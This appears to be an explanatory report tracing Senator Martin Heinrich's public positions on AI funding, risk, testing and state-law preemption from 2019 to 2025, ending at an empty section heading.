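# Martin Heinrich's public statements on AI risk, regulation and federal investment

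## 2019 to 2022: research money and competition with China

Martin Heinrich, a Democratic senator from New Mexico and an engineer by training, has worked on AI policy since early 2019. His state is home to Los Alamos and Sandia, two Department of Energy national laboratories that work mainly on nuclear weapons and national security. In 2019 he sat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, which writes the yearly defense policy bill, and the Intelligence Committee, which oversees the spy agencies. The laboratories and his committee seats both influenced his AI legislation. His first big AI bill reserved a grant for a nuclear weapons laboratory, and his main successes of these years became law as part of a defense bill.

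### The executive order and the caucus

On February 11, 2019, President Donald Trump signed an executive order launching the American AI Initiative and directing federal agencies to give AI research a higher priority. Heinrich responded the same day with his *Heinrich Statement On The American Artificial Intelligence Initiative* (2019). He welcomed the promise of more research and development, and the plan to prepare workers for "the enormous changes that will come as a result of this technology". He said that as an engineer he valued new technologies but was "also mindful of the challenges they present", and that lawmakers had to find "a careful balance" between reducing the risks and getting the economic and security benefits. He named transportation, health care, farming and national security among the areas where AI would matter. On risk, he promised only to keep "important ethical, safety,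 and privacy standards".

The same statement announced the Senate AI Caucus, which Heinrich founded with Rob Portman, a Republican from Ohio. A Senate caucus is an informal group of senators who share an interest. It can bring in experts, brief staff and help a member find a cosponsor in the other party, but it cannot pass or amend bills. *Senators Launch Bipartisan AI Caucus*, an article on the government technology news site MeriTalk, said one of the caucus's main goals was to connect members and staff with AI experts in companies, universities and the executive branch. The caucus's page, *Artificial Intelligence Caucus*, counts 15 bills that have become law since 2019.

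Heinrich named no gap in Trump's order in February, but by May he saw a need for more money and coordination. The administration's plan contained few specific proposals and no additional funding, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers Propose $2.2 Billion to Advance AI Over the Next Five Years* (2019), and people across the tech industry had criticized it for that. On a call with reporters, Heinrich credited the White House with making AI a national priority and said his new bill would supply the resources and the coordination across government. He wanted it to mesh with the president's strategy. His criticism was friendly, and he did not fault the order for lacking safety rules in either February or May.

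### The Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act

Heinrich introduced the bill, S. 1558, on May 21, 2019, with Portman and Brian Schatz, a Democrat from Hawaii. It would have authorized about $2.2 billion over fiscal years 2020 to 2024. (An authorization allows Congress to spend up to an amount. The money itself comes from separate appropriations bills.) The total can be rebuilt from the text in Bill Sponsor's *Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act* (2019):

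- The Department of Energy would get $300 million a year for AI research, computing hardware and up to five research centers.
- The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds university research, would set up as many as five centers for research and education, at $20 million a year each.
- The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the government's measurement and standards agency, would get $40 million a year to develop ways of measuring and benchmarking AI.

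That makes $440 million a year, or $2.2 billion over five years, with more than two thirds going to the Energy Department. One NSF center had to work on bringing AI into schools, and at least one had to be at a minority-serving institution. At least one of the Energy Department's grants had to go to a "national security laboratory" of the agency that runs the nuclear weapons complex. Two of the three such laboratories are in New Mexico. The bill exempted that grant from the competitive, merit-reviewed process that applied to the others.

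The bill also called for a coordination office under the White House science adviser, a committee of agencies to write a five-year plan, and an advisory committee of outsiders with no more than half its seats held by industry. It treated risk as a subject for research and set no limits on what private companies could build or sell. The initiative was to support work on identifying and minimizing bias in data and algorithms, and on metrics for the safety, security and reliability of AI applications. NSF was to keep funding research on accountability, on the social and ethical effects of AI, and on forecasting what future systems could do. Anyone applying to run an NSF center had to explain how it would deal with the ethics of data collection.

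### The argument from China

Heinrich's case for the money relied heavily on competition with China. "We will never compete with China from a federal spending level," he said on the May 2019 call, as Nextgov reported, and the United States would have spent less than China even under his bill. He argued instead for "targeted investments". At a Politico event held while the bill was pending, he said America could not match China in "raw dollars" but was much better at coordinating government with private industry. MeriTalk reported him saying that his bill would help with that coordination, which is why much of it dealt with offices and committees.

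Heinrich was also concerned about whose rules for AI would spread. On the May call he described China's rise in AI as a "grave danger to an ethical, global adoption of standards". He was blunter that summer, when he filed the bill as an amendment to the defense authorization bill for fiscal 2020. In *Heinrich Files Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act as Amendment to Defense Bill* he said that China does not respect civil liberties and privacy as the United States does, and pointed to mass surveillance and the "oppression of minority Uighurs in western China". He did not want such uses to "take root here", and warned that "important ethical, safety, and privacy principles" would suffer if the United States left the field to others.

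So Heinrich saw the ethical and competitive worries as largely the same, and his remedy for both was American investment. But while leading in research may well give a country more say over international standards, it doesn't stop that country's own police or companies from misusing the technology. Heinrich's remark about such uses taking root at home suggests that he recognized this, but his answer was still to "step up our efforts here domestically", by which he meant the bill.

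### What became law

The Senate referred S. 1558 to the Commerce Committee, and LegiScan's bill tracker entry, *Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act* (2019), marks it as dead. Its contents survived in the defense authorization act for fiscal 2021, an annual bill to which senators attach other business. Trump vetoed the act, but the House overrode the veto by 322 to 87 on December 28, 2020, and the Senate followed by 81 to 13 on January 1, 2021. Inside Global Tech's *Provisions in the National Defense Authorization Act Signal the Importance of AI* (2021) reports those votes and traces the act's AI sections to both Heinrich's bill and a House bill, H.R. 6216.

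Heinrich was therefore one of several contributors to the enacted law. His office's list of the provisions he obtained, *Senator Heinrich FY21 NDAA Provisions*, calls the law a "modified version" of his bill, which is a fair description. The table compares the bill with the law, using the enacted text in AGORA's *National AI Initiative Act* (2021), the section-by-section account in Stanford HAI's *Summary of AI Provisions from the National Defense Authorization Act 2021* (2021) and the yearly Energy Department amounts in Justia's *2021 US Code* (2021).

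| Part | Heinrich's bill, 2019 | The act, January 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| White House AI office | New coordination office | Kept, as the National AI Initiative Office |
| Committee of agencies | Four standing co-chairs; plan due in one year | White House science director and one rotating co-chair; plan due in two years |
| Outside advisers | Industry limited to half the seats | No limit on industry; new subcommittee on AI in law enforcement |
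| NIST | $200 million over five years | Nearly $400 million, plus a voluntary framework for managing AI risk |
| NSF | Up to five centers, $500 million | $4.8 billion for a much wider program, including a network of AI institutes |
| Energy Department | $1.5 billion and up to five centers, at least one at a nuclear weapons laboratory | About $1.15 billion, no centers |

On paper, the act was worth nearly three times what Heinrich had asked for, with almost all of the increase going to NSF. It was still small next to the $32 billion a year that he and three colleagues would call for in 2024. Energy was the only agency to get less than he had proposed. It lost its proposed centers, including the grant reserved for a nuclear weapons laboratory, which was the clause most obviously useful to New Mexico. The national laboratories did get something, since under the act the department is expected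 to make high-performance computing there available for AI research. NSF's two reserved centers, one for schools and one for a minority-serving institution, are also missing from Stanford HAI's account.

The act went further on risk than Heinrich's bill had. NIST had to write a framework for judging whether an AI system is trustworthy. The law enforcement subcommittee was to advise the president on bias, facial recognition and civil liberties. The main advisory committee had to report on progress toward artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most tasks, and on how to oversee AI through "regulatory and nonregulatory approaches". None of these provisions bound companies, and AGORA, a database of AI laws, classes the act as applying mainly to government.

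The same defense act incorporated two more of Heinrich's bills with Portman. One created a task force to plan a National AI Research Resource, a shared pool of computing power for researchers. The other ordered the Department of Homeland Security to report on deepfakes (convincing forged video, images or audio), including how foreign governments could use them against the United States. That December, the Washington think tank CNAS published a commentary calling the initiative the "closest thing to a national strategy on AI" that Congress had formally endorsed (CNAS 2020).

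### The Artificial Intelligence for the Armed Forces Act

Heinrich's military AI bills focused mostly on personnel. In 2019 the Armed Services Committee adopted his proposal for a career track for computer scientists in uniform. In his summary of the fiscal 2020 bill's AI provisions, he argued that the military should treat coding like a mission-critical foreign language. The Artificial Intelligence for the Armed Forces Act, which he and Portman introduced on June 16, 2020, also focused on personnel and drew on recommendations from the National Security Commission on AI, an expert panel that Congress had created. Bill Sponsor's *Artificial Intelligence for the Armed Forces Act of 2020* (2020) has the full text.

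Two parts dealt with the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, the Pentagon office responsible for bringing AI into use. Its director would hold three-star rank and report directly to the defense secretary or deputy secretary. The other parts would have trained Pentagon hiring staff in AI, pushed managers to use faster hiring procedures, let senior officers waive civil service requirements for strong candidates, and added a test of computational thinking to the exam that every recruit takes.

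This bill also died in committee, but its test for recruits and its guidance on faster hiring reached the final defense act. According to Heinrich's summary of the Senate version, Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, led the amendment on hiring guidance and he cosponsored it. The same summary shows that the Senate weakened his other proposals. His bill had required a three-star director who reported directly to the secretary, but the Senate text only encouraged this. The final act made the director report to the deputy secretary, which was close to what he wanted. That change matches a House subcommittee's plan described in CSET's *Legislative Roundup*, and Heinrich's list of his own provisions omits it. The three-star rank, the training for hiring staff and the waivers appear neither in his list nor in Stanford HAI's summary. Heinrich's *Artificial Intelligence* page later described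 him as "proud to pass" both acts, which was roughly accurate for the first but an overstatement for the second.

### How much weight risk had

Heinrich mentioned risk in most of his statements from these years, usually as a secondary point and usually as a reason to invest. He discussed it in most detail at the Politico event, where he said he wanted "policy guardrails" in place before "some event that sets us back for years". Guardrails later became his standard word for limits on AI, but here, according to MeriTalk's report, he mainly meant rules about which data AI developers may use and how to protect personal data. He feared a mistake big enough to turn the public against the technology, and said that getting the rules right early "prevents the type of backlash from the public that could set us back".

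This is a concern about safety, but the ultimate harm it describes is lost time. He was more direct about bias. "Data bias is something we really have to pay attention to," he said, and he objected to government using public data in a "black box" system whose workings nobody can inspect: "We need to know what AI is producing, and why." These were real problems in 2019. He did not talk about AI that escapes human control or helps someone build a weapon, and he didn't propose testing companies' systems before release.

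Heinrich's language shifted slightly toward safety in 2021, in a letter to the director of NSF that he signed with Portman. In the letter, published as *Heinrich, Portman Urge National Science Foundation To Prioritize Safety And Ethics*, the senators asked for research institutes devoted to AI safety and to AI ethics. NSF already considered both within other AI research, but the senators wanted people to pursue them "for their own ends". They defined safety as technical work to make AI systems less dangerous, and ethics as the analysis of matters such as fairness and discrimination. "In short, our AI systems must do what we want them to do," they wrote, which is close to how researchers describe the alignment problem. But the reason they gave was adoption. They argued that citizens had to trust AI before the country could "reap the benefits of AI at scale".

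That year the two senators also announced a pair of bills to carry out more of the commission's recommendations. In *Heinrich, Portman Announce Bipartisan Artificial Intelligence Bills*, Heinrich appealed to both public trust and national strength, saying that being open about how the government recruits its AI workforce would "send a clear signal to the world – and our adversaries". One of the bills, the Artificial Intelligence Capabilities and Transparency Act, included a $50 million Pentagon fund for promising AI prototypes. It was also the closest he came in this period to proposing outside checks on AI. NIST would have set up a way to certify organizations as competent to review the AI systems of the Pentagon, the Energy Department, the intelligence agencies and the FBI for their effects on privacy, civil rights and civil liberties. The reviews would have covered only the AI those agencies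 used, not AI that companies sold to the public.

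## 2023 and 2024: risks, guardrails and the Senate AI roadmap

After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, other senators began asking Heinrich for meetings, he said in TIME's *Martin Heinrich* (2024), part of the magazine's list of influential people in AI. They wanted to know "What is the AI Caucus" and what they had to learn "about this stuff". Portman had retired by then, and Mike Rounds, a Republican from South Dakota, was the new co-chair.

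Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, formed a working group on AI with Heinrich, Rounds and Todd Young, a Republican from Indiana. *What to Know in Washington*, a Bloomberg Government newsletter, reported in September 2023 that the four had met almost weekly since May, when OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked Congress to regulate AI. Heinrich also continued to push for a National AI Research Resource. In July 2023 he introduced the CREATE AI Act, which would have set up the resource instead of just planning it.

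### The AI Insight Forums

Between September and December 2023, the four senators held nine AI Insight Forums, where outside experts briefed senators and debated in front of them. More than 150 experts took part, according to the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group's *Driving U.S. Innovation in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the policy roadmap that came out of the meetings. The forums were closed to reporters and the public, which was controversial. Heinrich responded, in The Hill's *Senate AI co-chairman says action this year unlikely* (2023), that senators would write better laws if they heard "directly from some of these leaders".

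Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg, Bill Gates and Altman were among the 22 guests at the first forum, on September 13. Schumer said in Senate Democrats' *Majority Leader Schumer Delivers Remarks* that every guest raised a hand when he asked whether government needed to play a role in regulating AI. The question was easy to agree on because it left open what the rules would be. According to his office's readout, *Heinrich Convenes First Bipartisan Senate AI Insight Forum*, Heinrich was pleased with "just how nuanced" the discussion was and said it had not followed partisan lines.

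His office described the guest lists as balanced. Miller (2023), in *US Senate AI ‘Insight Forum’ Tracker* for the news site Tech Policy Press, counted 108 participants in the first six forums: 44 from industry, nearly 40 from civil society (including labor unions) and 14 from universities. The last forum, on national security, was much more lopsided. Most of its 21 guests came from technology and defense companies or had military backgrounds, while two represented civil liberties groups and one represented a union.

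The forums were closed, so the evidence for what Heinrich said in them is mostly the patchy quotations his office chose to release. On October 24, at the forum on innovation, he said the country had to think "carefully and strategically" about keeping its lead in AI, and that this would include "sufficient guardrails in place to minimize AI's risks". The release, *Heinrich Convenes Second Bipartisan Senate AI Insight Forum Focused on Innovation* (2023), does not describe those guardrails. He missed the elections forum on the morning of November 8, according to Schumer (2023) in *Senator Schumer Opening Statement, Fifth AI Insight Forum*. He was most specific on November 29, at the forum on copyright and transparency.

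### The risks he named

The table sets Heinrich's own remarks from 2023 and 2024 beside the roadmap, which he wrote jointly with three colleagues, two of them Republicans.

| Risk | Heinrich himself | The joint roadmap |
|---|---|---|
| Creative work | Wants fair pay and protection for intellectual property | Committees "may wish to examine" the effects on creators and publishers |
| Other jobs | Spoke up for constituents idled by the Hollywood strikes | Retraining, and a policy framework for workers whom AI displaces |
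| Unexplained decisions | People should know when AI makes decisions about them | Committees should explore when the law should require an explanation |
| Physical systems | Cars and other machines that AI controls need testing | A federal framework for testing self-driving vehicles |
| Elections | Questioned Alphabet and Meta about online threats | Grants to help local election offices prepare for AI |
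| Privacy and civil liberties | Little beyond the right to know when AI is in use | Existing civil rights law must apply; consider a ban on social scoring |
| Weapons | No known statement | Assess chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats that AI makes worse |
| Doomsday scenarios | No known statement | Listed among the risks in the introduction |

Creative work came up most often in Heinrich's statements. On October 13, 2023, he appeared in Santa Fe with the novelist George R.R. Martin and Melanie Moses, a professor at the University of New Mexico. He said AI should be a tool for people who create things and "not a replacement" (Senator Heinrich's office, *Heinrich Joins Fireside Chat on Artificial Intelligence and Future of Creative Economy*, 2023). Hollywood's writers and actors had gone on strike that year, partly over AI, and he had said in September that "a lot of constituents"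 were out of work as a result. He wanted the strikes settled soon but also said that "technology marches on".

He used almost the same words about creators at the November forum, calling for guardrails that would "protect intellectual property and fairly compensate creative work", according to his office's *Heinrich Convenes AI Insight Forums On Transparency And Intellectual Property*. The meaning of "guardrails" was fairly clear here, which was unusual for him. By September 2024, TIME reported, he had co-written a bill to stop AI models from using journalists' work without their consent, and another on AI's environmental impact.

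Heinrich's quoted remarks from 2023 and 2024 contain little on privacy or weapons. Between 2019 and 2021 he had talked about surveillance in China, biased data and government "black box" systems. In the later remarks he returned to the black box and largely left the other subjects to the joint text. Macri and Lee listed biological weapons and mass unemployment among the threats the four senators were trying to address, but those were the reporters' examples. On elections, *Heinrich Presses Top Tech Executives on Identifying and Combatting Threats*, published by his office, describes his questions at an Intelligence Committee hearing in September 2024. He told the companies they had a responsibility to find and remove content that could endanger election workers, a concern that applies to online threats in general as much as to AI.

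### Extinction and loss of control

The Senate's eighth AI Insight Forum, on December 6, 2023, was about long-term risks and "doomsday scenarios". Schumer (2023) said in *Senator Schumer Opening Statement, Eighth AI Insight Forum* that he and Young would lead an hour on the risks, then Rounds and Heinrich would lead an hour on solutions. Schumer asked whether AI might help someone create a deadly new pathogen, or surpass the smartest humans, and "what guardrails, if any" should follow.

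He also asked each guest for a "p(doom)", the probability that artificial general intelligence would end in disaster for humanity. Malo Bourgon, head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies catastrophic risk from AI, gave a double-digit percentage. Several others said zero. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told Miller that the zeros came almost entirely from people with "a financial interest in the matter". Schumer said afterwards that some guests were less alarmed about catastrophe than he had expected, according to Axios' *What to know about the last Senate AI forums of this year*.

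Miller's tracker, Axios and the Washington Examiner's *‘Doomsday’ artificial intelligence* do not quote anything Heinrich said in his hour on solutions. No statement by him about human extinction, or about AI escaping human control, has turned up from 2023 or 2024. This is weak evidence about what he believed, because he may well have discussed both subjects that morning, and a senator assigned to lead on solutions had presumably given the problem some thought. Still, nobody can fairly cite him in this period as warning of either danger or dismissing it.

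Two passages come close to a warning about AI takeover. The roadmap's introduction says the four senators, including Heinrich, "each recognized" a set of possible risks, including "the threat of potential doomsday scenarios", but it does not elaborate on them. In his own remarks at the November forum, Heinrich said that many of the most successful AI systems are too complicated for people to understand. He backed research into tools to interpret what such systems decide and into new designs that would be "more interpretable or controllable by design". Researchers who worry about losing control of AI want much the same thing. But Heinrich was talking about how to find and correct errors in high-risk uses, so it would be a stretch to read his remarks as a warning about AI takeover.

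The national security forum followed that afternoon. Portman returned as a guest, along with Charles McMillan, a former director of Los Alamos. Industry guests asked the government to make "big bets" on military AI, and a union president objected that the government should not spend billions on something so uncertain. The published accounts don't include Heinrich's contribution to this session either.

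### What should be tested, and who should do it

Heinrich gave his clearest account of testing on September 12, 2023, the day before the first forum, in a joint interview with Rounds for Washington Post Live. NM Political Report's *What's the threshold at which you begin to regulate something* takes its title from his question. He said some uses of AI are "very low risk" and he did not want to stifle them. But he wanted to test a product that will "drive a car or be in charge of a physical system" and know "with a great deal of certainty" how it would behave.

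This goes further than anything he had proposed by 2021 because it covers products that companies sell. At that point, he wanted outside reviews only for AI that certain government agencies used. "We need to" also sounds like a requirement. But the idea was not yet a detailed rule, because he did not say who would run the tests, what standard a product would have to meet or what would happen if it failed.

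Heinrich's threshold also depends on what a product is used for, which makes it awkward to apply to general-purpose models. An examiner can check how well a self-driving car does its one job. A large language model can write a poem, screen a job applicant or explain a laboratory procedure, and the company that built it may not know which of these its customers will want. The threshold would apply to a model once someone put it in charge of machinery, but it doesn't clearly cover a model that gives a person dangerous help. Heinrich did not propose testing the most capable models before release.

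In November he went a little further, saying that for "high-risk use cases" people need to understand in detail how an AI system works and how to correct its mistakes. Cynthia Rudin, a Duke University computer scientist who attended that forum, wanted a law against black-box models in high-stakes settings wherever an equally accurate interpretable model was possible. In his released remarks, Heinrich supported the research but did not call for such a law.

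He was just as noncommittal about how to regulate AI. Josh Hawley, a Republican from Missouri, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat from Connecticut, had just proposed creating a single AI regulator, requiring AI companies to have licenses and denying them immunity from lawsuits. The Hill reported that Heinrich and Rounds, when asked about these ideas, said they would consider them but that the Senate's committees should take the lead. Heinrich planned to respect the committees' existing powers, then "figure out where the gaps are and try to plug those gaps". He said he didn't disagree with Rounds about the committees' role, but he did not explicitly endorse Rounds's preference for light regulation.

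Heinrich was firmer about timing. Lawmakers had put off writing guardrails for the early internet and social media, and he told TIME in 2024 that it would be "unwise" to do the same with AI. He said the opportunities for "great things" were enormous, but the opportunities for abuse were "also substantial". In 2019 he had mainly feared that a mistake would turn the public against AI and set the technology back. By 2024 he saw the harm itself as reason enough to act early. TIME described him as neither a doomer nor an accelerationist, which fits his remarks reasonably well.

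### The Joint Economic Committee hearing

The national laboratories in Heinrich's state were the obvious candidates to test AI, and one of their directors testified before him at a Joint Economic Committee hearing on June 4, 2024. Heinrich chaired the committee, a panel of senators and representatives that studies the economy but does not write laws. Its vice chairman, David Schweikert, an Arizona Republican, presided at the hearing. The official record is the committee's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Potential to Fuel Economic Growth and Improve Governance* (2024).

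Heinrich asked Jennifer Gaudioso, who directs Sandia's Center for Computing Research, how the laboratories' history had prepared them "to steward AI development". She pointed to their computing power, scientific workforce and data. She said that ChatGPT had learned from the internet, and that the Energy Department could build more useful models by training them on its own scientific data.

Heinrich pressed her on this, because some of his colleagues still thought of AI "just as a really elegant chatbot". He described connecting a language model to models trained on science, so that a researcher could use ordinary language to look for "new alloys, new molecules, new pharmaceuticals". Gaudioso said a chemistry model would be like having a student intern who knew all of the world's chemistry. Heinrich then asked how the laboratories' data gave the United States "a leg up" over its competitors.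 She replied that much of it is public, but that Sandia also has secret data from designing nuclear weapons and hypersonic vehicles, and could train closed models on it to speed up that work.

In his questions, Heinrich treated the laboratories as places to build AI. Safety came up later, when Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, asked about a bill to regulate AI according to risk. Gaudioso told her that research into "what makes a model trustworthy" was at an early stage, and that the laboratories had long worked on the mathematics behind it. That is a decent argument for giving the laboratories a role in testing, but Heinrich did not pursue it in his spoken questions.

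Another witness, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, proposed a "learning period moratorium" on new AI regulation, possibly one that would override state laws. Heinrich also did not challenge this idea, which returned in 2025.

The official record almost certainly misattributes to "Chairman Heinrich" a remark passing on a warning that licensing AI would lock in the advantage of established companies. The speaker goes on to quote Virginia's state motto, and *Joint Hearing on "Artificial Intelligence and Its Potential to Fuel Economic Growth"* (Miller, 2024) attributes the remark to Don Beyer, a Democratic representative from Virginia. Heinrich's known position on licensing was still the one from September 2023, that the committees should decide.

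### The roadmap and the $32 billion

Some members of Congress hoped to pass AI rules by the end of 2023, but Heinrich said that September, "I don't see things coming together that quickly". He thought "a package in the following year" was possible. The roadmap, which the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group published on May 15, 2024, gave Senate committees 31 pages of advice but had no legal force.

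The roadmap called for federal spending on AI outside defense to reach "at least $32 billion per year" as soon as possible, a target the senators took from the National Security Commission on AI. This is more than seventy times the $440 million a year in Heinrich's 2019 bill. Press accounts differed on whether the $32 billion, the roadmap's best-known number, was a yearly level or a total, but the text is clear that it is yearly. The senators also asked for emergency funding to close the gap between current spending and the target, and supported additional defense money.

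Much of the list continued work Heinrich had been doing since 2019. It asked Congress to:

- pass and fund the CREATE AI Act;
- fund a research effort across the science agencies, including work on transparency, privacy and security;
- pay for programs that the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 had authorized but Congress had not fully funded, among them computing at the Energy Department's national laboratories;
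- fund testing at NIST, including the new AI Safety Institute.

The defense list includes the role for the laboratories that Heinrich's questions at the hearing left out. It supports "testbeds and model evaluation tools" at the National Nuclear Security Administration, which oversees Sandia and Los Alamos, and calls on the Energy Department and others to assess how AI could worsen chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. This joint text supports building the means to test models but does not require companies to hand them over.

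The roadmap discussed requirements for private AI. It said existing consumer protection and civil rights laws had to apply to AI, and that where the law requires a clear understanding of how an automated system works, an opaque one "may be unacceptable". It said committees should look for gaps and, "if necessary", place requirements such as transparency or testing on high-risk uses, case by case. Heinrich himself had taken a similar position the previous autumn, with fewer conditions. The senators were firmer about government purchases, writing that agencies "must ensure" appropriate testing of the AI they buy.

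Alexandra Givens, who heads the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, was among those who objected that the roadmap put investment ahead of rules. IAPP's *U.S. Senate AI working group releases roadmap*, from an association of privacy professionals, found "minimal calls for explicit guardrails" and contrasted the roadmap with the European Union's approach. The roadmap's wording largely supports these criticisms. The investment section requests a specific dollar amount as soon as possible, while most of the proposed safeguards are things for committees to "consider", "explore" or "review".

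The senators defended their approach by saying that the committees had to write the rules. They wrote in the introduction that they meant to complement the committees' work, because so many committees have jurisdiction over AI. Rounds had told reporters in December that if the four claimed "pride of ownership" up front, committees would be less willing to take up their ideas. That is a sensible reading of how the Senate works, and Heinrich had made a similar argument. But the senators did give the Appropriations Committee a specific spending figure, although it also makes its own decisions.

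Very little of this became law. Congress did not provide the emergency money, and the package Heinrich had thought possible never appeared. The CREATE AI Act expired when that Congress ended in January 2025, as did the Future of AI Innovation Act, one of the bills the roadmap cited as a model for its research competitions. The later law that most clearly matches the roadmap's proposals is the Take It Down Act, which Trump signed in May 2025. It criminalized publishing intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones. The roadmap had supported considering legislation on that subject, but the act was a separate bill with its own sponsors.

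## 2025: state AI laws and a faster pace for science

In May 2025, House Republicans put a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws into H.R. 1, the tax and spending package they called the One Big Beautiful Bill. The ban was a version of Adam Thierer's earlier idea of a pause on AI regulation. Heinrich opposed the ban, though on narrower grounds than some of his fellow Democrats. His own projects that year mostly concerned computing power for researchers and the use of AI in science, medicine and banking.

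### The state-law moratorium

The House text barred state and local governments from enforcing "any law or regulation limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems in interstate commerce, according to the law firm DLA Piper. The House Energy and Commerce Committee approved the ban by 29 votes to 24, according to IAPP's *Proposed federal moratorium on US state-level AI regulation passes House committee*. The full House passed H.R. 1 by 215 votes to 214 on May 22. IAPP's *Proposed moratorium on state-level AI regulation heads to US Senate* reports that the bill's drafters had by then exempted state laws that impose criminal penalties.

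States could still have passed AI laws. But Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, thought few would bother if they could not enforce them. Her office's *Summary of AI Moratorium Provisions and Impacts on State Laws* gives examples of what the ban would have blocked:

- Colorado's law requiring reasonable care against discrimination by high-risk AI systems;
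- California's rules on disclosing training data and marking AI-generated content;
- the parts of 17 states' privacy laws that let consumers opt out of automated profiling;
- state laws that let victims sue over sexually explicit deepfakes;
- possibly Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which protects performers' voices from AI imitation.

Several of these laws deal with risks that Heinrich had named. His page on AI lists dangers to civil liberties, data privacy, intellectual property and the "fundamental right to be treated as individual Americans". In 2024 he also cosponsored the DEFIANCE Act, a federal bill against explicit deepfakes. So the moratorium would have suspended state protections in areas where he thought people needed them and Congress had mostly not provided any.

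The Senate was considering H.R. 1 under reconciliation, which lets a budget bill pass with a simple majority. In such a bill, the Byrd Rule bars provisions that are mainly about something other than the budget. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chaired the Commerce Committee, therefore made the ban a condition of funding. States that wanted additional money from BEAD, the federal broadband program, would have to observe a "temporary pause" on their AI laws, according to Inside Privacy's *Senate nixes state AI enforcement moratorium for now*.

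Cruz and Cantwell disagreed about how much money was at stake. Cantwell thought the condition could cover the program's entire $42.45 billion, which Cruz denied, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Cruz, Cantwell Still at Odds on AI Moratorium and BEAD Funding* (2025). In *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks*, a paper for the liberal Center for American Progress, Alvarez (2025) also thought the condition likely reached well beyond the $500 million that H.R. 1 would add. The amount mattered because a state might turn down a share of $500 million to keep its AI laws, but would find it much harder to lose broadband money it was already counting on.

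Forty state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors opposed Cruz's plan. Cruz then agreed with Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, to cut the moratorium to five years and exempt some state laws, but she abandoned the deal. Shortly before 4:30 a.m. on July 1, the Senate voted 99 to 1 for Blackburn's amendment to remove the moratorium. The Senate Press Gallery's *Tuesday, July 1, 2025* (2025) lists Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, as the only senator who voted no. Heinrich and his caucus co-chair, Mike Rounds, therefore both voted to remove the moratorium, although they had disagreed about it in May.

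### Heinrich's condition for preemption

Heinrich explained his opposition to the ban on May 13, the day the House committee took it up. He did not think a ten-year moratorium was appropriate when Congress "hasn't exactly been forward-leaning in terms of creating logical guardrails ourselves". He said there would be a better argument for preemption, meaning federal law displacing state law, if Congress had passed bipartisan AI legislation. He hoped the proposal "won't go anywhere". Privacy Daily reported the remarks in *Multistate AI Group Seeks GOP Buy-In Against 10-Year Moratorium*.

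Heinrich objected that Congress wanted to stop the states from regulating AI without having regulated it itself, so a bipartisan federal law would answer much of his complaint. He didn't make the arguments that two other politicians did. John Hickenlooper, a Democratic senator from Colorado, told the same publication that the House proposal took "lawlessness to a new level", and Katie Fry Hester, a Maryland state senator, appealed to the Tenth Amendment, which reserves to the states the powers the Constitution doesn't give the federal government.

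He did not promise to support preemption if such a law passed, nor did he specify what the law should contain. A narrow law on labeling AI-generated images would count as bipartisan legislation, but it would not include the testing of physical systems that he had called for in 2023. He also did not say whether states could go further than the federal rules. Alvarez points to the Clean Air Act, which sets a national minimum and lets states adopt stronger protections. A senator could accept that kind of federal law and still reject one that barred states from exceeding the national standard.

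Rounds supported the House proposal. He said Congress had responsibilities over interstate commerce and that a "hodgepodge" of state AI rules would be a "bad outcome". He was open to changing the text but thought the concept was "correct".

The burden he described is real. State legislatures considered more than 1,000 AI bills in 2025, and at least 38 states adopted about 100 measures in total, according to Broadband Breakfast's *New Senate Bill Would Halt Federal Funding for Trump’s AI Executive Order*. A company that offers one model nationwide has to meet the strictest rules everywhere or build different versions. Small firms are the least able to afford the lawyers this requires, and even Alvarez, who opposed the moratorium, concedes that their worries may have some basis. Jared Polis, the Democratic governor who signed Colorado's AI law, supported a federal moratorium to give Congress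 time to find a national solution.

But Rounds's argument works better for a national standard than for the House text, which would have suspended state rules without replacing them with federal ones. Sean Heather of the US Chamber of Commerce made an argument with the same weakness at a House hearing in May, when he said Europe would never let its member states regulate AI by themselves. But the European Union has its own AI law, so the comparison fits Heinrich's condition rather well.

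Rounds's appeal to interstate commerce also has limits, because Congress's power to regulate products sold across state lines doesn't settle whether it should suspend state laws for ten years. Even if Congress does nothing, courts can strike down state laws that discriminate against or unduly burden interstate commerce, under a doctrine called the dormant commerce clause. But the Institute for Law & AI expects the best-known state safety laws for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems, to survive such challenges. That would make the "hodgepodge" mainly a policy problem, which Congress could still choose to address, as Rounds wanted.

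The weak point in Heinrich's position is that Congress may never meet his condition. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) notes that disagreement over preemption has doomed recent federal privacy bills. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican in the House, argued that state legislators feel "creative ownership" over their rules and then resist a national law. If he is right, each year of waiting makes the federal law Heinrich wanted harder to pass.

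A moratorium could easily have delayed that law too. Companies that want relief from state rules would have had it for ten years, so they would have had much less reason to bargain over federal ones. Alvarez argues that conflicts between jurisdictions often push Congress to legislate, and gives the example of the 1990s court rulings that led to the federal law on online platforms' liability. Heinrich's argument was a good reason to reject this ban, but it offered no way to get Congress to act. He was partly responsible for that, since the 2024 roadmap had left binding rules to the committees.

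The July vote doesn't show that Rounds came to agree with Heinrich. The text had changed several times since May, and the deal between Cruz and Blackburn had just collapsed. Alvarez attributes the lopsided result more to how Cruz had drafted the provision to fit the budget rules than to near-unanimous opposition to preemption.

### The defense bill and the executive order

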